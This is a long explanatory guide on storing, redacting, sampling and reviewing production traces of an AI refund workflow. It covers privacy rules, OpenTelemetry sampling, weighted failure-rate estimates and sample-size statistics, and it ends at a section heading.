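A program can redact a trace before saving it by removing names, addresses and card numbers. A leak from the storage system then won't expose those details, but nobody can restore one that later turns out to matter. For the refund, the shop could replace the delivery date with "34 days since delivery". A reviewer could still compare 34 with the time limit, but couldn't check whether the shop had the right delivery date. Automatic redaction can also remove the wrong text. A rule that deletes long numbers to catch card details might delete the order number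 too.

The shop could replace each customer's name with a consistent code so that a reviewer can follow one person across several traces. The record would still be personal data under the GDPR, because the shop could identify the customer from the code. The shop should also mark each replacement, or the reviewer might think the model had received the redacted text.

Redaction should leave the retrieved policy alone, since it contains no personal data.

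A team can store the customer's messages in a separate, more restricted database and keep a reference to them in the ordinary trace, along with the steps, times and document versions. Engineers can see the trace, but only authorised reviewers can open the messages, and the database records each time they do. If the trace includes the policy's version and the dates it was in force, an engineer could discover the refund error without opening the customer's message.

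This works less well when the fault involves what the message said. Suppose the customer had written that the parcel arrived a week later than the shop's records showed, and the model ignored that claim. An engineer without access to the message would see a normal refusal. Restricted access also makes it harder to search many cases for a phrase or pattern, and a reviewer may have to wait for permission.

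The European Union's July amendments set strict conditions for companies that need sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must then use safeguards such as pseudonyms, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect people well, but they could prevent an outside reviewer from examining the data, and once it is deleted, nobody can repeat the original check on it.

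The shop could delete message content after 30 days but place a hold on any disputed case, which stops deletion until someone resolves the dispute. The GDPR allows a company to refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for legal claims. Under the July amendments, the EU's AI Office can also impose holds by ordering companies it supervises to keep data it needs to assess compliance.

If a customer complained on day 40, a hold would come too late to save the message. Because holds preserve only disputed cases, those would be the shop's only complete older cases after six months, and they are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. To avoid this bias, the shop could select random cases before the deletion date, redact them, and keep them for a fixed review period.

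A hold must also cover any document that a trace identifies without reproducing, such as the old refund policy.

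## Which traces should be stored, and which should a person read?

Before a reviewer judges anything, a company chooses which traces to keep (*storage sampling*) and which stored cases a person reads (*review sampling*). Software often makes the storage choice within seconds, before anyone knows which cases will matter, and a reviewer can't recover a discarded trace.

### Deciding at the start or the end of a run

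With *head sampling*, the software decides whether to keep a trace when the run begins. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, the most common form bases this decision on the trace identifier and a chosen percentage. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification still in development, uses the last part of the identifier as a random number between 0 and 2^56. To keep 10% of traces, each service keeps those whose number falls in the top tenth of that range. All the services use the same identifier and cut-off, so they keep or drop a trace as a whole without exchanging messages about it.

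Head sampling is simple and takes little compute, but the choice of which traces to keep doesn't depend on what happens during the run. At a 10% sampling rate, the shop would lose the traces of nine in ten crashed runs, the same share as for ordinary runs.

*Tail sampling* selects which traces to keep by applying rules to their contents once the run is over, or nearly over. A company might keep every trace with an error, every trace that took longer than five seconds, and a random 10% of the rest. The software must hold all the spans until it applies the rules, and the spans of one trace must all reach the same machine. OpenTelemetry warns that this can take dozens or even hundreds of machines for a very large system.

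OpenTelemetry's tail sampler, documented in *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), by default waits 30 seconds before evaluating a trace and holds up to 50,000 traces. If the memory fills up, it drops the oldest traces, sometimes before it has evaluated them. A company can also set a maximum trace size, and the sampler immediately drops any trace that exceeds it. This protects the machine, but the largest traces may come from the long agent runs that a reviewer most wants to see.

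The 30-second wait is a problem for slow cases. Suppose a refund pauses for two hours until an employee approves it. The sampler decides whether to keep the trace long before the approval arrives. If the record of that decision is gone by then, the sampler treats the approval as a new trace and decides again, so it might keep the approval even though it discarded the steps that led to it. The shop could prevent this by setting the sampler to store its decisions for longer.

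The refund case raised no error and ran at normal speed, so its trace would not be stored under the rules for errors and slow runs. It would be stored only if it fell in the random 10%. If the workflow had wrongly refused 1,000 customers for the same reason, about 100 of their traces would be stored, easily enough for a reviewer to discover the outdated policy. But if one of those customers complained, that customer's trace would probably be missing.

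The shop could add a rule that keeps the trace of every refusal, which would have saved this one. But somebody has to think of such a rule in advance, and it would not save traces of refunds that the workflow wrongly approved.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that engineers often guess wrong about which traces they will need. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied Alibaba, which combined head and tail sampling. Over 30 days, an average of 27% of analysts' trace searches failed because the sampler had discarded the trace. In one example, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier that nothing had marked as important at the time.

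### Should a company store every AI trace?

Some vendors recommend keeping every trace. Sentry's *Sampling Strategies*, documentation from a maker of monitoring software, argues that recording an agent run costs far less than the model calls in it, so it makes little sense to economize on traces. It adds that a company keeping 10% of its traces can't see 90% of its agents' failures. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* argues that an agent's output varies from run to run, so a lost trace may have been the only evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

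Both pages promote tracing products, and a vendor that charges by volume earns more when its customers keep everything. Sentry gives no figures for its cost comparison. Its 90% figure is right for investigating individual complaints, but a random 10% sample of the shop's traces would still provide 20,000 a month, plenty for estimating a failure rate.

The cost argument does hold for the shop. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) put the same scripted run through seven agent frameworks and found that they stored 188 to 1,254 kilobytes for identical content. At those sizes, 200,000 refund requests would take up 38 to 251 gigabytes. At the storage price Huang and colleagues use, $0.50 per gibibyte per month, the shop would pay roughly $20 to $120 for each month of traces it holds. A tracing vendor may charge more, but the amounts are small for a shop of this size. OpenTelemetry also advises against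 sampling for systems that produce tens of small traces per second or fewer, and the shop produces far fewer.

At the other extreme, a large shopping system at Alibaba generated about 20 pebibytes of traces a day, or some 20 million gigabytes. At that volume, a company has to discard something. Mint, which Huang and colleagues built, separates the pattern that many traces share from the values specific to each one. It keeps the pattern for every request but the values only for selected requests, which reduced storage to 2.7% of the original on average. If a refund request wasn't selected, a reviewer could probably see which steps ran, but not the customer's message or the 34 days.

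Sentry suggests another fallback of sampling the traces but writing a short log entry for every model call. Its example entry contains the model's name, the amount of text, the duration and whether the call succeeded. Like the default trace, that entry would not contain the 30-day limit. If the shop added the outcome and the version of the policy document to each entry, it could find every refusal based on the old policy, even where the full trace had not been kept.

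Privacy is a stronger reason than cost for the shop to limit what it stores, since keeping every customer's message may be unlawful even if storage is cheap. The shop can still store the steps, outcomes and document versions for every case and delete the personal text sooner.

### How to choose which cases to read

Even if the shop stores every trace, it still has 200,000 cases a month to read. At five minutes each, that would take about 100 full-time employees.

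Husain and Shankar, who teach and write about evaluating AI systems, compare five ways of choosing cases in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025, last updated September 2026). The table below also covers stratified sampling and selection guided by earlier labels, and applies each method to the refund error.

| Method | Cases a person reads | What it tends to miss | Would it find the refund error? |
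|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any case, with equal chance | Rare problems, if the batch is small | Yes, if the batch includes a refusal between 31 and 45 days |
| Stratified | Random cases from each of several groups defined in advance | Rare problems that don't follow the groups | Very likely, if one group is refusals just past 30 days |
| Clustering | Examples from each set of similar traces | Differences that the measure of similarity ignores | Perhaps not, because a wrong refusal at 34 days resembles a correct one at 50 |
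| Extreme values | The slowest, longest or costliest runs | Faults in ordinary-looking runs | No |
| AI flags | Cases that a model marks as likely failures | Problems the model doesn't know how to find | Only if the model has the current policy |
| Complaints | Cases that customers object to | Problems that customers don't report | Only if a refused customer disputes the limit |
| Labels so far | Cases chosen in light of those already judged | Kinds of failure that nobody has labelled yet | Not the first instance, but it could quickly find the others |

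Extreme values are a popular way to choose traces because they are easy to compute, and they have some connection with quality. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier research on coding agents in which longer and more variable runs were often associated with failure. This makes sense for an agent that keeps trying to fix a bug, but the refund workflow always takes about six steps, so length is a poor indicator of whether it chose the right policy.

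Some teams read only the unusual cases. CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, published one team's account of running hundreds of agent sessions a day. A program flags loops, high costs and tool errors, and people review only the flagged sessions. The team also warns that agents produce "plausible-looking output that's subtly wrong", the kind of failure those flags are least likely to catch.

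Complaints and other user feedback bring up problems the developers didn't anticipate, as Anthropic notes in a January 2026 guide to evaluating agents. But few users give feedback, and those who do are self-selected. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied a coding assistant at Google and found that users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only about 2% of conversations.

It's also hard to guess which way the ratings lean. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people mostly respond when something breaks, and cites a live system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about 75% of the ratings people gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude in late 2024 were positive. So a company can't correct for the bias by assuming that its ratings are always too harsh.

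Using labels to select traces (*active learning*) is useful once a reviewer has found a problem. In a setup Husain and Shankar describe, an AI coding agent clusters the traces and picks examples from each cluster. Whenever the reviewer labels an example, the agent updates its list of failure types and looks for similar cases or different failures. If a reviewer marked the 34-day refusal as wrong and noted the policy text, the agent could search for every other refusal that relied on the same text.

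Husain and Shankar recommend exploring broadly at first and relying more on targeted signals as a team learns what goes wrong. They also advise including some random traces in every batch, because every targeted method depends on what somebody already suspects. A person could first see the refund error in one of those random traces.

If a random batch turns up few problems, reviewers can write requests that test the limits of the system's rules, as Husain and Shankar (2025) suggest in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* The shop could submit invented requests at 29, 31, 44 and 46 days after delivery. The refusal at 31 days would expose the outdated policy without anyone reading a customer's case.

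### Correcting for unequal selection

Targeted selection finds more failures per hour of reading, but it distorts any rate reviewers calculate from the results. Suppose a program flags 10,000 of the shop's 200,000 cases as suspicious, and reviewers read 200 random flagged cases and 200 random unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the month | 10,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |
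| Cases read | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Failures found | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Failure rate among cases read | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Chance that a case was read | 1 in 50 | 1 in 950 | |
| Estimated failures in the month | 3,000 | 3,800 | 6,800 |

Pooling the cases gives 64 failures out of 400, or 16%. That figure is far too high because flagged cases make up half of the sample but only 5% of the month's cases. Applying each group's failure rate to its actual size gives 6,800 failures out of 200,000, or 3.4%.

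The correction also changes where the shop should look for failures. Only four of the 64 failures in the sample came from the unflagged group, but that group contains an estimated 56% of all failures, and a team that read only flagged cases would miss all of those. The unflagged estimate of 3,800 is based on only four cases, so it is much less certain than the flagged estimate of 3,000. One more failure among the unflagged cases would have added 950 to the total.

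The same correction works for any number of groups, and even if every case has a different chance of selection. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general rule. Let π be a case's *inclusion probability*, the chance that it ends up in the sample. Each failure in the sample then counts as 1/π failures:

**estimated failure rate = (sum of 1/π over the failures found) ÷ (number of all cases)**

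In the example, each flagged failure counts as 50 and each unflagged failure as 950, so the sum is 60 × 50 + 4 × 950 = 6,800.

This works because each failure, whatever its π, adds an average of one to the total over repeated samples. For example, reviewers have a 1 in 950 chance of reading an unflagged failure, and it counts as 950 if they do.

The rule requires that every inclusion probability be known and that none be zero, as de Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*. If reviewers never read unflagged cases, those cases have a probability of zero, and no weighting can recover the 3,800 failures among them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a paper on estimating very rare errors, keeps every probability above zero by mixing ordinary random draws into its targeted ones. This also limits how large any weight can become. The random cases that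 Husain and Shankar recommend for discovery can also be used for measurement, as long as the team records how it drew them.

Pinterest uses this kind of correction every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. A model gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to be selected. A small constant added to every score keeps each post's chance above zero. The score is used only for selection, not to decide whether a post breaks the rules, and the estimate divides by each post's selection probability to correct for the uneven sampling. The share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times as large as in samples selected by views alone. The resulting estimates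 correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would have given Pinterest a different picture.

Favoring high-risk posts too heavily in the sample makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the uncertainty range by about 46%. But when they raised the score to the fourth power, so that high-risk posts dominated the sample, the range became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few violations always have low scores. If the sample includes one, its enormous weight distorts the estimate, and if it doesn't, the estimate comes out too low.

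A poor risk score can cancel the benefit too. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared selection methods on six sets of predictions from ordinary classifiers. On a breast cancer data set with 50 labels, selecting by risk score gave slightly less accurate estimates than random selection. Dividing the cases into groups, then selecting by risk within each group, did better than random selection. On images of handwritten digits with 100 labels, this combined method reduced the average squared error to about a ninth of that from random selection. However, selection by risk alone was best on two of the data sets at some sample sizes. The shop could reasonably start by grouping cases by outcome and days since delivery, and use a risk score within the groups only after checking that it predicts failures.

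### Why both stages must record their probabilities

A case's inclusion probability is the chance that its trace is stored and then read by a reviewer. If the shop stores one in ten ordinary traces and a reviewer reads one in 50 of those, an ordinary case has a one in 500 chance of being read, so each failure the reviewer finds among ordinary cases should count as 500.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the shop had stored all 10,000 flagged traces but only a tenth of the others, or 19,000. Reviewers again read 200 from each group and find 60 failures among the flagged traces and 4 among the others. Someone who knew only what was in storage would give each unflagged failure a weight of 95 instead of 950, and would estimate 3,380 failures among 29,000 stored cases, or 11.7%. That rate is correct for the stored cases but not for all the cases the shop handled, and reviewers couldn't detect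 the mistake from the archive unless the shop had recorded the storage rate.

OpenTelemetry's specification attaches this information to the trace itself. Each kept trace carries the cut-off it passed, which software can use to calculate an *adjusted count*, OpenTelemetry's name for 1/π. Any later stage that discards more traces must update the cut-off. If a stage selects traces in a way that makes the probability unknown, it must erase the cut-off so that software doesn't calculate a wrong count from it.

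Multiplying the two rates gives the overall rate only if the two stages choose traces independently. If each stage keeps 10% and both use the same part of the trace identifier to choose, the second stage keeps everything that passed the first. The overall rate is then 10%, and someone who assumed it was 1% would estimate ten times too many failures.

Tail sampling makes inclusion probabilities harder to work out. OpenTelemetry's sampler can label each trace with the rule that kept it, if a developer turns this on, but the label alone may not give the probability. If the sampler keeps all errors and 10% of everything, a trace with an error has an inclusion probability of 1, even if the label names the 10% rule. The probability is harder still to work out if a rule limits the number of spans per second, or if the sampler drops traces when its memory is full, because it then depends on how busy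 the system was at that moment. Both leave busy periods underrepresented in the stored traces.

Customers' complaints have no known inclusion probability. Statisticians can try to estimate it, or they can divide cases into groups, estimate quality within each group, and weight the results by the groups' true sizes. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* builds on the second approach. That approach works if the customers who complain resemble the others in their group. Among the shop's refused customers, those who complain probably differ from the rest, because they are more likely to have checked the published policy.

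Feedback can affect how long a conversation is stored as well as whether it is reviewed. *Who's in Charge?* explains that Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations longer than ordinary ones, so the older conversations available are ones that someone chose to rate. The researchers used them to look for changes over time but warned against comparing the rates in this sample directly with those for general use. The trends could also mislead if the kind of person who leaves ratings changed over that period.

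## How many cases should people review?

The number of cases to review depends on what the shop wants to learn. To settle a dispute over one refund, reviewers need only that customer's case. The table gives an example of each kind of question about the whole system. Its numbers apply when reviewers pick cases at random, each with the same chance, and judge them all correctly.

| Aim | Example | Cases to read | Time at five minutes each |
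|---|---|---|---|
| Discover failure modes | Have a 95% chance of seeing a failure mode that affects 1% of cases | 299 | 25 hours |
| Estimate the failure rate | Measure a rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points | 457 | 38 hours |
| Rule out a high rate | Show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, if no failures turn up | 59 | 5 hours |
| Detect a change | Have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 8% between two months | 1,056 in each month | 88 hours a month |

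### Discovering failure modes

Suppose a failure mode affects a share p of all cases. One random case misses it with probability 1 − p, and n random cases all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

**chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Cases read | Affects 5% of cases | Affects 1% | Affects 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 95% | 26% |
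| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

At the shop, a failure mode in the last column would still affect 200 customers a month. If the outdated policy led to 1,000 wrong refusals a month, or 0.5% of cases, a random batch of 100 cases would have only a 39% chance of including at least one.

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend that a person annotate at least 30 traces before an AI agent suggests any failures, because early suggestions can bias the reviewer. They also advise reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing until new traces stop revealing new failure modes or changing existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point *theoretical saturation*.

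According to the table, 100 cases is a sensible minimum for finding common problems but far too few for rare ones. The percentages don't apply directly to the method in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), because an agent picks a varied set of traces instead of a random one. This should bring up rare failures sooner if they look unusual.

Saturation also doesn't prove that the list of failure modes is complete. If a failure mode affects 1% of cases, 30 random cases will miss it 74% of the time. When an agent chooses cases by their similarity to known failures, reviewers may find no new failure modes only because the agent didn't search elsewhere.

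A better check is to count the failure modes that reviewers have seen exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of random cases read gives the Good–Turing estimate of how often a further case will show an unseen failure mode. If six failure modes appeared only once in 100 random cases, about 6% of further cases would probably show a new one, so the reviewers should keep reading.

Even a complete list goes out of date when the system changes. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), from the same series of guides, recommends a new analysis after changes to prompts or models. It suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces at a time, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones a week between those reviews. These are rules of thumb from practice, not experimental results. If the shop read 100 random cases every month, it would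 have a 70% chance of seeing a 0.1% failure mode within a year, but about 2,400 customers would have experienced it by the end of that year.

### Estimating the failure rate

Two random samples from the same month will usually contain different numbers of failures. The *standard deviation* measures this spread. If the true failure rate is p, the share of failures in a random sample of n cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n).

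In large samples, this share falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate about 95% of the time. To limit that distance to a chosen margin e, the shop sets 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to e, squares both sides and solves for n:

**n = z²p(1 − p)/e²**

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Lu (2020) derives the same formula in *Estimating Instrument Performance* for people who test instruments such as radiation detectors. For a failure rate of about 5% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² = 456.2, so the shop needs 457 cases. A margin of 1 point would take about four times as many, or 1,825.

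The shop has to guess p before measuring it. A guess of 50% is always safe because p(1 − p) is largest there, but it requires 2,401 cases for the same 2-point margin. A small pilot sample would usually give a better guess.

Once the reviewers have finished, the shop needs a *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Suppose 5 of 100 cases failed. The textbook method takes 5% plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations, which gives 0.7% to 9.3%. The Wilson interval gives 2.2% to 11.2%. *CogniLoad* (2025), a paper on a reasoning benchmark, writes out the formula, in which p̂ is the share of failures in the sample:

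**(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√((p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4n)/n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

The textbook method calculates the standard deviation from the sample's failure rate. If the sample contains too few failures by chance, both the estimate and the standard deviation are too low, so the interval is too low and too narrow. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share, with the standard deviation calculated from that true rate. When the true rate is 5% and reviewers read 100 cases, the textbook interval contains the true rate about 88% of the time and the Wilson interval about 97%.

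Researchers disagree about how much this matters in AI evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook method for tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) replies that many specialised tests have only tens or hundreds of questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over success rates from 0 to 100%, and the method is worst near the ends of that range, where a decent production system's failure rate usually lies. If a sample contains no failures, the textbook interval has zero width, which would imply that the system certainly never fails.

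Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Both take only a few lines of code, so the shop has little reason to use the textbook interval for a small sample.

#### The margin on a weighted estimate

When reviewers deliberately read more of the suspicious cases, the margin takes a little more work. In the earlier example, they read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged cases and estimated a failure rate of 3.4%. Each group adds to the variance, the square of the standard deviation, in proportion to the square of its share of all cases:

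0.05² × (0.30 × 0.70/200) + 0.95² × (0.02 × 0.98/200) = 0.000091

The square root is 0.0095, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.9 points. The shop's failure rate is therefore probably between 1.5% and 5.3%, or about 3,100 to 10,500 failures a month.

A simple random sample of 400 cases would have had a margin of error of about 1.8 points and included about 14 failures. By reading more flagged cases, the reviewers found 64 failures, but this did not make the estimate more precise because 97% of the variance comes from the unflagged group. If they had read 59 flagged and 341 unflagged cases, the margin would have been about 1.5 points and they would still have found around 24 failures.

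Even the 1.9-point figure is approximate, because the unflagged sample contained only four failures. The Wilson interval for the failure rate in that group alone runs from 0.8% to 5.0%.

### Why "review 1% of traffic" is a poor rule

The formula for n doesn't include the number of cases the shop handles, so it strictly applies only to an unlimited supply of cases. For a total of N cases, the shop can divide n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, but this makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of the total. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, lists population size as having "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small".

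| Cases a month | 1% of them | 95% interval if 5% of the 1% sample failed | Cases needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% to 24% | 372 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 4.1% to 6.0% | 456 |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 4.9% to 5.1% | 457 |

A small company that reviews 1% of its cases learns almost nothing about its failure rate. A very large company that reviews the same share spends over 16,000 hours a month on precision it probably doesn't need. The large company may still have good reason to review more cases than the small one, since a failure mode affecting 0.1% of cases harms 20,000 of its customers a month, compared with two at the small company. In that case, it should choose a smaller margin of error, or a rarer failure mode to search for, and calculate the sample size from that.

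### Ruling out a high failure rate

Sometimes the shop only needs to know that failures are rarer than some limit, perhaps before it lets the workflow approve larger refunds. If the true failure rate is p, a random sample of n cases contains no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the answer is roughly:

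**upper limit on the failure rate = 3/n**

If reviewers find no failures in 300 cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial shows no instance of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so 300 cases without a failure would put the rate below about 1.5%.

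The shop can also turn this into an acceptance rule, which states in advance how many cases to read and how many failures to allow. To show that the failure rate is below 5%, it could read 59 cases and accept the system only if none failed. A system with a 5% failure rate would pass this test 4.8% of the time.

Financial auditors use almost the same number. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor will tolerate *deviations*, or departures from a required procedure, in up to 5% of items. Finding none in a sample of 60 supports the conclusion that the true rate is acceptable, but finding two or more does not. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of that size would still contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time.

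The drawback of allowing no failures is that good systems often fail the test. A larger sample with some failures allowed gives the same protection against a 5% failure rate and is fairer to a better system:

| Failures allowed | Cases to read | Chance that a system with a 2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The shop must choose a row before anyone starts reading. On the sample worksheet in GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2024), US government auditors define a deviation and record the sample size and acceptable number of deviations before they select the sample. The worksheet also has a space to record tests of whether the list of items is complete. If the shop drew its 59 cases from a list that left out crashed runs, for example, it could not use a clean result to judge those runs.

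Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who cannot test an item by any suitable method should ordinarily count it as a deviation. In an acceptance test, the shop should likewise count a case as a deviation when its trace lacks the policy text. If reviewers replaced such cases with readable ones, they could systematically exclude the parts of the workflow with the worst records.

A single failure still deserves attention whatever the test result. HUD OIG (2024), the US housing department's internal watchdog, tells auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every exception and report it, but does not require them to enlarge the sample. If the 34-day refusal appeared in the shop's sample, reviewers would learn more by finding its cause than by reading another 59 random cases.

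### Detecting a change

To find out whether the system has got worse, the shop has to compare estimates from two samples, and both are uncertain. Miller gives the standard deviation of the difference between two independent estimates as the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. With n cases from each month, that is √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

The shop also has to choose the *power*, the chance of detecting a change of a given size if it happens. For 80% power, the expected difference must exceed the 1.96 standard deviations required for significance by another 0.84. Solving for n gives:

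**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

People would need to review about 1,056 cases a month to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take only about 432, but a rise to 6% would take more than 8,000.

Many reviews are much too small to detect a change in the failure rate. If the shop read 100 random cases each month, it would detect a rise from 5% to 8% only about 14% of the time, even though that rise means 6,000 more failures a month. With 457 cases, enough to estimate each month's rate fairly well, the chance is still about 45%. A report of "no significant change" from a sample of 100 is very weak evidence that quality has held steady.

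The shop would need fewer cases if it already knew the old rate. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a US government statistics handbook, gives a formula for comparing one new sample with a known rate. In its example, a manager whose product line has 10% defects needs about 102 items for a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, using a one-sided test for increases. For the shop's rise from 5% to 8%, with the same confidence and power as before, the formula gives 478 cases. But this works only if the 5% comes from a much larger earlier sample. If it comes from last month's 478 cases, the calculation leaves out the sampling error in last month's rate.

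A company comparing two versions of a system can instead run both on the same cases. Miller recommends this *paired* comparison because some cases are hard for both versions, and that difficulty cancels out when the company compares the results case by case. If the two sets of results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of cases needed. Comparing March with April lacks this advantage because the cases are different.

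### Using one sample for several aims

The shop doesn't have to draw all these samples separately. The PCAOB lets auditors use one sample for two purposes if they take the larger of the two required sizes. A random sample of 457 cases chosen to measure the failure rate also has a 99% chance of including at least one example of a failure mode that affects 1% of cases, and about a 37% chance for one that affects 0.1%.

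A team that picks varied or suspicious cases to discover problems can't use those cases to measure a rate unless it recorded each one's chance of selection.

### When cases come in groups

Suppose reviewers choose customers at random and read every request each customer made. If the shop's records list the wrong delivery address for one customer, all of that customer's requests may fail, and reviewers will learn little new from the second and third.

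Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if cases from the same customer are no more alike than cases from different customers, and 1 if they always have the same result. With m cases per customer, the required sample grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

With three cases per customer and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the shop would need about 914 cases instead of 457.

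Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on AI evaluations. One set contained school maths problems generated from templates, so problems from the same template differed only in details. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between draws of about 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% intervals, which treated the problems as unrelated, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

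For that comparison, the simple design effect predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 2.77, but it grew by a factor of 3.52. Qiu attributes the gap to the small pool of templates. The 100-template draws used up much of the pool, which made their scores unusually stable. The shop has a much larger pool, so the simple design effect should be more accurate there.

The effect can also be small. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, tasks from the same project were only slightly alike, with ρ around 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Miller found that accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the margin of error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another.

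The shop therefore needs to estimate ρ from its own data. Qiu found that results from ten earlier AI systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system to within about 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. The shop could use past reviews in the same way. Python libraries such as *evalci* (2026) calculate error bars for grouped data, but no software can make up for a sample with too few groups. When Qiu took all 40 tasks from a single project, a standard correction for grouping produced intervals that never contained the true score. The shop would have the same problem if it read 400 cases from one afternoon and some faults last only a day.

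The simplest solution is to draw individual cases at random from the whole month. Few of the 457 would then share a customer or a day, and the design effect would be close to 1. It wouldn't matter that a single outdated policy caused hundreds of failures, because each case would still have the same chance of selection.

### When reviewers make mistakes

All the formulas so far measure *sampling error*, the uncertainty from reading only some of the cases. Reviewers can also misjudge the cases they read, and the PCAOB's standard warns that an auditor may fail to recognise an error even after examining every item.

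Suppose 5% of cases are failures, and reviewers catch 80% of them but also wrongly mark 3% of the correct cases as failures. They would report a failure rate of about 6.9%. Reviewing more cases would narrow the confidence interval around 6.9%, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 5%.

If the shop knew both error rates, it could correct the estimate, but it would need about 1,034 cases instead of 457 for a 2-point margin. It would also need a more reliable way to check the reviewers' judgments, and uncertainty in that check would widen the margin further.

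Missed failures are especially harmful when reviewers find nothing. When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was and how many patients it covered for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of cases. If reviewers catch 80% of failures, the shop needs 74 clean cases instead of 59 to rule out a 5% failure rate. Reviewers who don't have the current refund policy will miss every wrong refusal like the one at 34 days, even if they read all 200,000 cases.

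### When the shop wants an answer for each group

A sample that is large enough for the whole shop may be too small for any one part of it. If the shop sells in five countries and wants a 2-point margin in each, it needs about 457 cases per country, or 2,285 in total. If reviewers find no failures in 300 cases, 30 of which are in French, they can use the rule of three to put the overall rate below 1%, but the rate for French requests could still be as high as about 10%.

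The important group for the refund error is requests made 31 to 45 days after delivery. If these make up 1% of cases, a random sample of 457 would include only four or five of them. The shop would do better to sample that group separately and weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

Testing many groups also creates false alarms. If the shop tests 20 groups for a change at the usual 5% significance level and none has changed, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change, assuming the tests are independent.

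*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues for using an explicit statistical model of the results, which can separate sources of variation and estimate how difficult each test item is. This could help a company with many small groups, but the results depend on whether the model's assumptions fit the data.

### When reviewers keep checking until something appears

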